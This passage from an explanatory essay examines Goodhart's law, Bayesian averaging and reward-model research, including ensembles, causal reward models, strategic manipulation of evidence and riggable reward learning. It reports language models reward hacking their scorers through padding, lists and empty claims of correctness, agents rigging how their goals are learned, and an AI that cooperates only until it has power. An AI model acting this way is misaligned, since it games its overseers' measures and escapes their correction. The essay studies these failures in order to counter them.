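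In Manheim's example, an AI whose designers believe that people want only endorphins in the brain might fill the universe with drugged rats. If the designers give that idea half the weight, and give the other half to a definition of life satisfaction that has to be achieved differently, the best plan changes, because a plan that produces satisfied people also produces plenty of endorphins and scores well on both measures. Manheim conceded that the endorphin metric is so bad that half a universe of rats might still be likely.

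Demski replied with the example of an agent that gives even odds to two hypotheses, that only paperclips are valuable and that only staples are. Suppose a length of wire makes 100 paperclips, 100 staples, or 40 objects that serve as both. Making only paperclips or only staples has an average value of 50, while making the dual-purpose objects has an average value of 40. The agent therefore turns all the wire into one product and risks having picked the wrong one. It would make the dual-purpose objects if the wire yielded more than 50 of them. Demski's point was that uncertainty doesn't by itself lead an agent to satisfy every hypothesis.

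Manheim accepted this in general but thought causal uncertainty was different, because acting on the real cause should improve all the metrics correlated with it, while pushing up one metric does little for the others. He suggested exploring this with causal graphs in which an agent controls a random subset of the variables.

In the tutoring case, averaging over more metrics makes manipulation harder but doesn't rule it out. Suppose learning causes three metrics: a test score, a teacher's rating and next year's grades. For the same money, the foundation can raise learning by 1, which raises each metric by 0.8, or coach pupils for the test, which raises the test score by 2 and leaves the other metrics unchanged. Coaching scores higher on the test alone (2 against 0.8) but lower on the average of the three metrics (0.67 against 0.8). It would score higher on the average too if it raised the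 test score by more than 2.4. With n metrics of this kind, coaching for one of them scores higher on the average if it raises that one by more than 0.8 × n.

The defence fails if the metrics share a cause other than the goal. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the two tests, training in test-taking raises both. If the foundation averages three multiple-choice tests, and training in technique raises each by 1, then technique beats teaching by 1 to 0.8, and adding more such tests doesn't change this. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* suggests combining several proxies as future work, partly because combining reduces variance. That helps with errors that are independent across proxies, but much less with shared errors.

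### Reward models that look for causes

Reward models face the same problem. They learn from records of people comparing existing answers, whereas training a language model to write high-scoring answers is an intervention. If people preferred longer answers because those tended to be more thorough, the language model can raise its score by padding its answers.

Several groups have tried to make reward models respond only to what makes an answer good. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a training term to keep the score the same when irrelevant aspects of an answer change, and applies it to biases such as length and sycophancy. This method requires someone to decide beforehand which aspects are irrelevant.

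*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model meant to work without anyone naming the irrelevant features in advance. CausalRM splits its internal representation of an answer into two parts and calculates the reward from only one, the "causal" part. Training penalizes the amount of information in that part. A second predictor is trained to predict the preferred answer from the other part, while that part is trained to make the prediction fail.

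To test it, they planted a meaningless correlation in a set of dialogue preferences. In the training data, they added a stock opening phrase to 80 per cent of the preferred answers and 20 per cent of the rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair had the phrase, it was the preferred one about 16 times out of 17. In the test data, they added the phrase to 30 per cent of both kinds. A standard reward model picked the preferred answer 59.2 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent when trained and tested without the phrase. CausalRM's accuracy fell only from 72.3 to 70.6 per cent.

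The standard model's accuracy fell by about as much as one would expect if it always chose the answer with the phrase when only one answer had it. In the test data, 42 per cent of pairs have the phrase on exactly one answer. A model that always chose that answer would be right in half of those pairs, which would lower its overall accuracy from 70.6 per cent to about 62.

Yang and colleagues also trained a language model against each reward model on mathematics problems. Before this training, the language model got 66.9 per cent of the final answers right. GoalRM and InfoRM are earlier designs that also try to filter out irrelevant features.

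| Reward model | Mathematics pairs ranked correctly | Final answers correct after training | Accuracy lost to the planted phrase in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% | 11.4 points |
| GoalRM | 68.3% | 72.5% | 8.9 points |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% | 4.0 points |
| CausalRM | 70.1% | 74.0% | 1.7 points |

InfoRM ranked existing answers almost as well as the standard model, but training against it made the language model much worse. Predicted reward and real accuracy diverged during that training, which Yang and colleagues interpreted as reward hacking. InfoRM had also been the second most resistant to the planted phrase, so resistance to one false cue in dialogue did not predict what would happen in mathematics.

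It isn't clear why CausalRM was unaffected by the phrase. Its objective favours whatever predicts the labels, and the phrase predicted them very well in the training data. Nothing in those data shows that the phrase is only correlated with the labels, so some other feature of the design must have kept it out of the causal part. The results are good evidence that the method resists this cue, but weaker evidence that it finds causes.

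In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) get the causal information from outside the preference data. They ask a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy, and have it rewrite answers to improve or damage one attribute at a time. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. It also trains on pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question and labeled as ties, which teaches it to disregard features such as length when neither answer is relevant.

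With a 9-billion-parameter base model, this raised the average score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, to 87.8 per cent, compared with 82.5 per cent for an earlier method of adding training examples. It also did better on 21 of 23 kinds of edit that don't change an answer's meaning, such as paraphrasing. But with a different base model, with 7 billion parameters, accuracy on the hardest chat questions fell from 64.8 to 61.7 per cent.

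The rewriting is an intervention on the answers, but nobody asks people which version they prefer. The label comes from the instruction to improve or damage the answer, subject to a check. The added examples therefore train the reward model on the language model's assumptions about what causes quality. If those assumptions are wrong about some attribute, the reward model will learn the same error.

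## What happens when someone shapes the evidence on purpose?

In most of the examples so far, the evidence was misleading by accident, as when a marker used the wrong answer key or a class had a good week. In adversarial failure, another party with its own aims decides what the foundation sees.

Averaging uses evidence only through the likelihood, the probability that each hypothesis gives to that evidence. A foundation whose likelihood describes honest pilots will interpret every report as the result of an honest pilot, including reports a provider has doctored.

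### Why more reports can make the error worse

Suppose again that true values have mean 0 and variance 1, and that each pilot adds noise with variance 4. One provider's programme is worth 0, the average for applicants, but the provider adds 3 to every result it reports. Under the foundation's likelihood, reports centre on the true value V, but this provider's reports centre on V + 3. If n reports average x, the posterior mean is nx/(n + 4), and here x is about 3.

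| Reports | Posterior mean | Standard deviation the foundation attaches to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 0.20 |

After one report, shrinkage gives some protection because the foundation discards four fifths of the reported value, including four fifths of the inflation. But shrinkage corrects for luck, which averages out over many reports, and the added 3 does not average out. After a hundred reports, the foundation is nearly certain of its estimate, but the true value is more than 14 of the foundation's standard deviations away.

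The foundation would have trouble noticing the inflation, because the reports scatter around their average exactly as much as its noise figure implies. The only odd thing is how high that average is, since about one programme in 740 is worth more than 3. The provider could have made it less suspicious by adding 1.5 instead, since about one programme in 15 is worth more than that. If every applicant adds 3, the average report will be 3 instead of 0, but that could also mean a strong year. From the reports alone, the foundation can learn only the sum of the average value and the average inflation.

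### Who did the selecting

A provider can achieve nearly the same thing without falsifying any figures. Suppose it runs a hundred pilots of the worthless programme and submits only the ten best. Those ten average about 3.5, and the foundation estimates the programme's value at 2.5.

Dawid showed that selection makes no difference to a Bayesian who already has all the data. That result covers only the foundation's own choice of what to look at. The foundation has ten of the hundred reports, because the provider withheld the other ninety. That withholding is further evidence, and the likelihood for ordinary pilots leaves it out.

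The foundation has to allow for the selection, as with the earlier provider that submitted only its best pilot. Ten reports averaging 3.5 are typical of a worthless programme with a hundred pilots, so the estimate falls to about 0. But the same ten reports would justify an estimate of 2.5 if the provider had run only ten pilots. The foundation therefore needs to know how many pilots the provider ran, or at least have probabilities for the possible numbers.

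### A foundation that expects inflation

Now suppose the foundation knows that providers inflate their reports. Each of the ten applicants sends one report, and the amount added averages 3 across providers, with variance 5, and is unrelated to the quality of the programme. The foundation subtracts 3 from every report and treats the remaining variation in inflation as more noise. The total error variance is then 4 + 5 = 9, and

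M = (x − 3) / (1 + 9) = 0.1 × (x − 3).

The slope is 0.1, compared with 0.2 for honest reports. Once the likelihood accounts for the manipulation, the theorem about overestimation applies again. The best of ten reports averages 7.87, but the foundation forecasts 0.49, which is what the programme is worth on average.

With honest reports, however, the best of ten was worth 0.69. The foundation has removed the overestimate but still chooses less well, because providers inflate their reports by different amounts, which hides some of the differences between programmes. If every provider added 3, the foundation could subtract it and lose nothing. Extra reports from the same provider don't help much. If a provider always adds the same unknown amount, even unlimited reports lower the foundation's variance for the programme's true value only from 1 to 0.83.

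A foundation that kept dividing by 5 would pick the same programme, since the ranking is the same, but would forecast a value of 1.57. If it could instead renew the familiar programme worth 1, it would abandon that programme about 95 per cent of the time for one worth about 0.5 on average, so it would do better to ignore the reports. The foundation that models the inflation would switch less than 1 per cent of the time.

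Inflation may also be correlated with quality. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) gives the example of sellers who pay for fake reviews and may also cut corners on their products. In the tutoring case, if the correlation between inflation and true value is below about −0.45, a higher report is evidence of a worse programme, and the foundation should prefer the provider with the lowest report. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation for college admission tests, because well-prepared students also tend to have more help with test technique.

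### When the manipulator reacts to the rule

The amount of inflation in these examples didn't depend on what the foundation did with the reports. If providers inflate more when more depends on the report, the foundation can't estimate the inflation once and subtract it. The problem is then a game, in which each side's best move depends on the other's.

Computer scientists call one such game strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in the parents' home predicts a pupil's success at school. If a school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy an attic full of unread books. In the formal game, a player called Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting cases. A player called Contestant sees the rule and may alter the case, at a cost that both players know. Jury wants to classify the original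 cases correctly, and Contestant wants to be accepted while keeping that cost low.

Suppose that programmes with an honest score above 5 deserve a grant, that inflating a score by one point costs any provider 1, and that a grant is worth 2. If the foundation publishes a pass mark of 5, providers with honest scores between 3 and 5 will inflate them to get a grant. If it publishes a pass mark of 7, only providers above 5 will find it worthwhile to reach the mark, and the foundation will classify every programme correctly. Hardt and colleagues prove a general version of this for costs they call separable, where each possible report has a price and changing a report costs the difference between the two prices. For these costs, an efficient algorithm can learn a rule from labelled examples that comes as close as one likes to the best possible accuracy. The method burdens deserving providers, since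 one with an honest score of 5.5 now has to spend 1.5 on inflation to get its grant.

Hardt and colleagues prove that, with general cost functions, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. A foundation can therefore have a perfect model of the manipulator and still be unable to calculate what to do.

The pass mark of 7 works because every provider faces the same costs. Frankel and Kartik study agents who differ in their ability to game a measure. In the foundation's terms, a provider's report is

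x = V + β × γ,

where γ is the provider's gaming ability and β is how steeply the grant rises with the report. The foundation wants the grant to match V, so it pays β × x plus a constant. Frankel and Kartik's numerical example has no noise, and V and γ are uncorrelated with variance 1. The table adds the average squared gap between grant and true value, assuming that the constant corrects for average inflation.

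| Rule | β | Slope that fits the resulting reports | Average squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nobody games | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Adjust until rule and reports agree | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit in advance to the best slope | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

The middle row is the posterior-mean rule if V and γ are normally distributed. Its forecasts are right on average, and no other grants would be better given the reports. But the foundation can improve on this rule by committing to a flatter one. Lowering β slightly misallocates almost no money, because the grants were already the best possible for those reports, and it reduces gaming, which makes the reports more informative.

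The flatter rule works only if providers believe the foundation will keep to it. Once the reports are in, the foundation would do better to use a slope of 0.74. If providers expect this, they will inflate their reports more, and repeated adjustment leads back to 0.68. Frankel and Kartik add that competition can have the same effect, since a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores loses out to banks that don't.

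This limit comes more from when one averages than from averaging itself. A foundation will choose 0.59 if it calculates the average outcome of each possible rule, including how providers react, but it will end up at 0.68 if it waits for the reports and then calculates the average value of each grant.

Another party can also shape evidence by choosing which tests to run. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, imagine a prosecutor who wants a conviction whatever the truth, and a judge who convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses the investigation and must report its full result. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt if the defendant is guilty, and does so with probability 3/7 if the defendant is innocent. It points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60 per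 cent of cases. Half of the defendants in those cases are guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

The judge knows exactly what the prosecutor is doing and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The posteriors are 0.5 in 60 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, which average to the prior of 0.3, as they must for any investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule places no other restriction on how the prosecutor spreads the posteriors. The judge's beliefs are therefore calibrated, but only the prosecutor benefits from the investigation. The judge decides correctly in 70 per cent of cases, the same as by acquitting everyone without any investigation, whereas a full investigation would have raised this to 100 per cent.

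According to Kamenica and Gentzkow, letting the prosecutor withhold results would change nothing if the judge knows which investigation took place and the prosecutor cannot fake a result. Medical journals create similar conditions when they require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. A foundation could likewise require providers to register their pilots, so that it would know how many results a provider had withheld.

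### Hypotheses that predict well until someone relies on them

A manipulator can also exploit the way evidence builds trust. Suppose the foundation uses an outside assessor and considers three hypotheses: the assessor guesses at random (probability 0.5), always judges correctly (0.4), or judges correctly until a very large grant is at stake and then recommends whoever has paid for it (0.1). The assessor then gets ten small cases right. Random guessing would do that about once in a thousand times, so its probability drops almost to zero. The other two hypotheses predicted the record equally well, so both of their probabilities double, to about 0.8 for the assessor who always judges correctly and about 0.2 for the corrupt one.

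The odds between the honest and the corrupt assessor stay at four to one however long the record grows, just as no trial below 10 hours could distinguish Steady from Burnout. Here, though, the corrupt assessor chooses the point where the hypotheses diverge, and will choose one where the stakes are high.

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant applies this reasoning to the agent's own hypotheses. His example is the universal prior, which gives some probability to every computer program that could have generated the agent's observations, and more to shorter programs. Some of those programs might simulate agents with aims of their own. Such a program could predict accurately until it gained a high weight, then make predictions that lead the agent to do what the simulated agents want. Garrabrant mentions this only briefly and doesn't estimate how likely it is. He sees the same mechanism in an AI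 system that does what people want only while it lacks the power to do otherwise.

Realizability offers less protection here than elsewhere because it limits the agent's total log loss, which measures accuracy rather than money. One wrong prediction about the largest grant may add little to that loss and still lose more money than all the correct predictions gained.

The average still accounts for the danger if the corrupt hypothesis is on the list. For the large grant, the foundation would give the loss from following a corrupt recommendation a weight of 0.2, and might well commission a second opinion. If it had never considered corruption, it would be more than 99.8 per cent sure that the assessor was honest. More generally, Demski grants in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that maximizing the average would eliminate every kind of Goodhart failure if the distribution were correct, because it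 would already account for adversarial effects.

### When the agent can influence what it learns

The agent itself can shape the evidence. An agent that learns what to value by asking people has an incentive to get answers that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg analyse this problem in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, using the example of a child who asks a parent which career to aim for and adopts whatever goal the first parent names. Becoming a banker brings a reward of 10 if that is the right goal, and becoming a doctor brings a reward of 1 if that is the right goal.

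Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". A child who maximizes the reward it expects to end up with will ask the mother, and so chooses its own goal. Armstrong and his colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the average of the reward functions it expects to learn. A riggable process can lead to plainly bad choices. If asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under either goal, the child will still ask her, because it gets 9 that way and only 1 by asking the father.

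They also define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can't change, so that the answers are only evidence about those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can still be manipulated. In one example, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent should want its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it will want the other side to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable, but the agent will swap them because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

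Armstrong and his colleagues trained simple agents on a small grid where an agent could walk to the father, the mother, some money or a stethoscope. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother's answer counted as correct.

| Situation | Behaviour of the agent | Reward it expected | Reward by the correct goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both parents would say "doctor" | avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 |
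| Each parent equally likely to say either, independently | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 |

In the first case, the agent could predict the answer, but its learning process changed the goal only when it heard an answer, so it was better off not asking. A Bayesian who treated the right career as a fact would have updated on the predictable answer without hearing it.

The example of the judge and the prosecutor shows why a proper posterior can't be rigged in this sense. The average of the possible posteriors equals the prior for every investigation, so an agent that investigates a fact can't expect to push its beliefs in a preferred direction. If the child pressures the mother into saying "banker", a likelihood that includes the pressure gives her answer no weight. Rigging becomes possible when an agent treats an answer as deciding what is valuable, instead of as evidence about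 it. Armstrong proposes to secure realizability by defining human preferences as the output of a specified procedure, so the agent must not be able to change that procedure's inputs.

The paper's general fix is to base the agent's goal on what would have happened without the agent. Suppose an agent is told to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now. That goal is highly riggable, since the agent can write the message itself. The goal becomes uninfluenceable if the agent is told to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched it on, because nothing it writes can change what that reward would have been. In the grid, agents with a goal of this kind behaved correctly in both situations. But Armstrong and his colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to work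 out a great deal in advance.

### Is averaging useless against a manipulator?

Demski concludes that overcoming adversarial failure seems to require randomized choice, which the simple argument for averaging doesn't cover. Averaging does nothing against this failure if the likelihood doesn't include a manipulator, because the doctored reports are then misinterpreted in the same way under every hypothesis. It can help if at least one hypothesis describes the manipulation, even roughly.

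In the earlier example, a provider adds 3 to every report on a worthless programme. Suppose the foundation starts with a small probability that this provider adds 3, and otherwise assumes it is honest. The table shows the foundation's estimate of the programme's value if the reports average 3.

| Reports | No suspicion | 1 per cent suspicion | 10 per cent suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
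| 10 | 2.14 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 2.88 | 1.63 | 0.31 |

A hundred reports averaging 3 are about 76 times as probable if the provider adds 3 as they are if it is honest, because programmes worth 3 are so rare. The reports therefore raise the probability that the provider adds 3 from 10 to 89 per cent, and the estimate falls by nine tenths, to 0.31. An honest programme that really is worth 3 would get the same estimate, because it would send in the same reports.

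A provider who knows the foundation's model can get round it by inflating its reports less. If it adds 1.5 instead of 3, the reports are equally probable under both hypotheses, so the foundation still gives inflation a probability of 10 per cent and estimates the worthless programme at 1.15. To prevent this, the foundation would have to include hypotheses with smaller amounts of inflation and work out which of them a clever provider would choose, which makes the problem a game again.

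If the foundation models the manipulator correctly, so that its posterior is right, using the reports can't make it worse off on average than having no reports, because it can always disregard them. The judge does exactly as well with the evidence as without it. In Frankel and Kartik's example, the posterior-mean rule does much better than giving everyone the same grant, with an average squared gap of 0.32 instead of 1.00.

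Rough models can help too. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using a cost function that only approximated what spammers lose by changing a message. They varied the true amount of gaming above and below the model's prediction. Their rule was more accurate than a standard classifier even when gaming was slight.

Demski's main reason for doubt is that the world is much more complicated than any distribution an agent can write down, since the agent is a small part of it. This is a worse problem with a manipulator than with noise, because a manipulator can look for a tactic that the foundation left out of its likelihood. In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) recommends pre-gaming, in which the people who propose a measure first imagine how they would cheat on it. The foundation could use this to find hypotheses about providers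 that its likelihood lacks. Manheim also suggests choosing the measure after providers have acted, so that they can't aim at it. That limits gaming without requiring the foundation to predict it, but providers may find it unfair.

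## What have experiments with averaged reward models shown?

Most experiments on averaging concern reward models, which developers fit to people's choices between pairs of answers so that the scores predict the choices. The usual rule is

P(people prefer answer 1 to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U₁ − U₂)),

where U₁ and U₂ are the two scores. If one answer scores 1 higher than the other, for example, people should prefer it 73 per cent of the time.

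Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, trained a language model for a long time against a small reward model, then asked it for an example of a company that gives back to the community. The answer degenerated into repeated phrases about compliance, integrity and quality. The small reward model scored it 7.1, while a much larger one, which stood in for human judgement, scored it −0.9. Researchers use the term over-optimization for cases like this, where the proxy score keeps rising while the true value falls.

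### Why an ensemble resembles a posterior

One remedy is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and average their scores. The members fit the human choices about equally well but score unfamiliar answers differently, so each is something like a value hypothesis that the evidence has not ruled out. Their mean score serves as the posterior-mean utility M, with each member equally probable.

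Averaging reward models only roughly resembles averaging utility over value hypotheses. Most of these experiments use three to five models, whereas a posterior covers every hypothesis with a probability above zero. The models usually learn from the same human choices and often start from the same pretrained language model, so they may differ only in accidents of training, such as the order of the data. Developers also don't specify a prior. How a model scores an answer unlike any in its training data depends on its architecture and pretraining, and developers don't choose those to reflect what people probably value.

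The theorem about overestimation gives a check on the likeness. If the mean score were a true posterior mean, picking the top scorer from more candidates could not lower the expected true value, because the top M can only rise as candidates are added, and the true value equals M on average. So if the true value of the pick falls as the search widens, the mean score is probably not a posterior mean. (The fall isn't proof, since the theorem averages over all the value functions that might have been the right one, and an experiment has only one.)

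### Errors that members share

Averaging reduces error only to the extent that the members make different mistakes. Suppose each of K members makes an error with variance s², and the errors of any two members have correlation r. The sum of the K errors has variance K × s² + K(K − 1) × r × s². Dividing by K² gives the variance of the mean's error:

s² (r + (1 − r)/K).

With s² = 1, the variance is as follows.

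| Members (K) | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.505 | 0.901 |

When the correlation r between members' errors is 0.5, averaging ten members reduces the error variance to 0.55 of a single member's, and no number of members can reduce it below 0.5. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) express this as an effective number of members, K/(1 + (K − 1) × r) for K members, which is 1.8 for ten members at r = 0.5. They measured the errors of four real scorers and found an effective number of about 1.5, which implies an r of about 0.56.

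Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. They prove, under what they call mild assumptions, that averaging n reward models shrinks the gap between the trained language model's reward and the ideal at a rate of 1/√n. The typical error of a mean shrinks at that rate when the members' errors are uncorrelated (r = 0). At r = 0.5 it levels off at 71 per cent of a single member's error, so the result can't describe an ensemble whose members share mistakes about particular answers.

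An ensemble mean also overestimates the value of the option it selects, because it isn't shrunk toward the prior mean. Suppose ten assessors each score the tutoring foundation's ten applicants. True values have mean 0 and variance 1, and each assessor's errors have variance 1 and correlate with the other assessors' errors at r = 0.5. On average, the programme with the highest mean score gets 1.92 and has a true value of 1.24. With a single assessor, the winner gets 2.18 and has a true value of 1.09. The ensemble improves the choice and cuts the overestimate from 1.09 to 0.68. To remove the rest, the foundation would have to divide the mean score by 1.55, the variance of the true values plus the variance of the mean's error.

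The foundation can't work out the divisor, 1.55, from how much its assessors disagree, because their disagreement reflects only the errors they don't share, which have variance 0.5. If it treated these as the only errors, it would calculate an error variance of 0.05 for the assessors' mean, divide by 1.05 and forecast 1.82 for a programme worth 1.24.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no other analysis of the scores would help. If every assessor rates programmes with glossy brochures one point too high, the scores are the same as if those programmes were one point better. Only evidence from outside the ensemble can distinguish the two cases. This undermines methods that treat disagreement as a warning sign. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, cut reward hacking by up to 93.6 per cent in small simulated tasks by trusting rewards less where the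 ensemble or the simulated annotators disagreed. The method assumes that the amount of disagreement limits how wrong the reward can be, which is false when the error is shared.

### Five reward models and 12,500 answers

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Following a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, they replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion parameters. They then trained much smaller reward models, most often with 44 million parameters, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. Each ensemble had five members, trained on the same data with different random seeds. Because human annotators often disagree, some versions flipped a quarter of the labels.

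The researchers then generated up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, picked the one with the highest mean score, and looked up its gold score. With correct labels, picking by the mean did not lead to over-optimization, and the ensemble methods ended up to about 30 per cent ahead of the average single reward model. With flipped labels, the ensembles' advantage grew to as much as 75 per cent. But the gold score of the answers picked by the mean eventually fell as the number of answers grew, so the mean was no longer behaving like a posterior mean.

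The likely cause is errors that only one member makes. If one member overrates an answer by 10 and the other four are right, the mean is still 2 too high, and a search through 12,500 answers will find such cases. Taking the lowest of the five scores prevented the fall, which suggests that at least one member usually scored the bad answers low. A larger ensemble would dilute these errors further, so this part of the failure is regressional. Occasional very large errors and having only five members made it worse.

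Causal failure is an unlikely explanation, because the same language model wrote both the training pairs and the 12,500 candidates, and the experiment only selected among those candidates. The results can't distinguish regressional from extremal failure, however, since the answer selected from 12,500 may differ from anything in the training pairs.

Coste and colleagues also trained a language model against the ensemble, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. With flipped labels, the mean worked best with a penalty ten times as strong as the best one for the other methods. Training can produce answers that the original model would almost never write, so causal Goodhart failure is also possible.

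### The flaws that every member had

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used real human preferences and varied how much the members of an ensemble had in common. They pretrained a language model five times, changing only the random seed, then turned each copy into a reward model five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without adding false claims.

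The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs. But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time, both for Reddit summaries and for the assistant. The human choices had left the models' scores for the best answers largely undetermined, much as observations below ten hours of tutoring can't distinguish Steady from Burnout.

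Averaging helped here. Reward models with 3 billion parameters were used to select Reddit summaries, and the table shows how often a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the original language model.

| Scorer that picked the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90.0% |

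As the correlated-error formula predicts, averaging reward models helped less when they had the same pretraining, because they overrated the same answers and so their errors were more correlated (higher r).

Eisenstein and colleagues then trained language models against the ensembles of reward models. In the human data for the assistant task, about 8 per cent of answers were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After training against the mean of five differently pretrained reward models, about half of the answers were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied about twice as much text from the post. News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and dropped numbers. Ensembles helped little on that task, probably because every member gave high scores to short, vague summaries, which make few claims that could be wrong.

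The ensemble members shared these flaws, so averaging did not remove them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for cases that are hard to judge but underestimate it far from the training data. Training moves the language model's answers into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. Adding more members of the same kind would not have helped, which distinguishes this failure from the one Coste and colleagues found.

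### Tests with known answers

In most of these experiments, a stronger scorer stands in for true value. Coste and colleagues used a gold model, which defines the truth because it wrote the labels, but it may be simpler than human preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger reward model, which learned from the same human choices as the ensemble and could share the ensemble's errors. They checked it with a general language model that had not been trained on those choices. Its judgments also favoured ensembles but showed more over-optimization, with win rates falling as training moved further from the original model.

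Afrin and Shihab show that an imperfect stand-in also distorts the results in the opposite direction. Researchers calculate each member's error by subtracting the stand-in's score from the member's, so random noise in the stand-in enters every member's error and looks like a shared mistake. Afrin and Shihab's figure of 1.5 effective members relied on a learned stand-in, so it may be too low. Two stand-ins with independent errors would solve the problem, but good ones are hard to find. On open-ended prompts, the rankings from two candidate stand-ins had a correlation of −0.21.

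In school mathematics problems, a program can check the final answer against the correct one. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 answers to each problem and tried every combination of five scorers. On 120 test problems, the mean of all five picked a correct answer 10 per cent of the time, while a perfect chooser would have picked one 37 per cent of the time. The mean did better than the average single scorer by 2.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8, and clearly reduced the overstatement of the chosen answer's score. No other way of combining the scorers that they tried, including weights based on how the errors correlate, picked correct answers detectably more often than the plain mean. The result fits the theory of regressional failure, in which averaging mainly corrects the estimate and improves the choice less. However, only 3 per cent of the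 language model's answers were right, so the comparison rests on few correct answers.

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) ran a harsher test by training a language model against other language models. An evaluator read each solution and the question "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log of the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy on school mathematics at first rose from about 30 per cent to over 90 per cent, although the reward did not use correct answers. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The solutions filled up with empty assurances, such as the claim that the only logical conclusion was that the answer was correct.

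Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the language model being trained and three models from different developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed as before. This is stronger evidence of shared error than the list-writing assistant provides, because the evaluators came from different model families and an exact check measured the true value. Outside evidence did help. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator's prompt included the correct answer for 10 per cent of the problems, and 1 per cent worked nearly as well. This agrees with Afrin and Shihab's proof that scores alone can't reveal a shared error.

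Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) provide much weaker evidence in *Pessimism's Paradox*. They trained a language model on fixed preference data at three levels of conservatism, meaning how strongly training held the model to its original behaviour. They then trained each version further against the mean of three reward models and measured the gap between the reward and accuracy on mathematics problems. Their measure of cumulative damage was 31.1 for the least conservative version, 43.0 for the middle one and 145.8 for the most conservative. They conclude that more conservatism in the first stage makes reward hacking worse in the second.

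Three points would fall in rising order by chance one time in six. The damage measure also divides accuracy by its starting value and counts only the periods when reward is ahead. For the least conservative version, the gap reached about minus three million, probably because its first batch contained no correct answers, so accuracy was divided by almost zero. Any later success would then have hidden the damage. The proposed explanation was that conservative training narrows the range of outputs, but the three versions had almost identical entropy, a measure of that range. The conservatism setting also changed the penalty in the second stage, so the experiment varied two things at once. It also didn't include a single reward model for comparison, so it can't show what averaging contributed.

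### Reward models with an explicit posterior

A few groups have tried to calculate a posterior rather than imitate one with an ensemble. Yang, Robeyns and colleagues started from a normal prior over the adjustable weights of a reward model. They found the most probable weights given the human choices, then approximated the posterior by a normal distribution around them, with a width that depends on how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. They also treated the score as a linear function of the weights near that point, so each answer has a normal distribution of possible scores, centred on the score of the ordinary trained model.

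The posterior mean is therefore the ordinary score, so averaging over this posterior changes nothing. In a test with up to 12,500 answers per prompt and a 7-billion-parameter gold model, selecting answers by that score led to over-optimization in the largest searches. An ordinary ensemble did significantly better. The explicit posterior helped only when Yang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for uncertainty, which is a different rule from maximizing the average. Their result applies to the approximation and may not hold for a full posterior, which need not be symmetrical around the most probable weights and could have a lower mean for answers far from the data.

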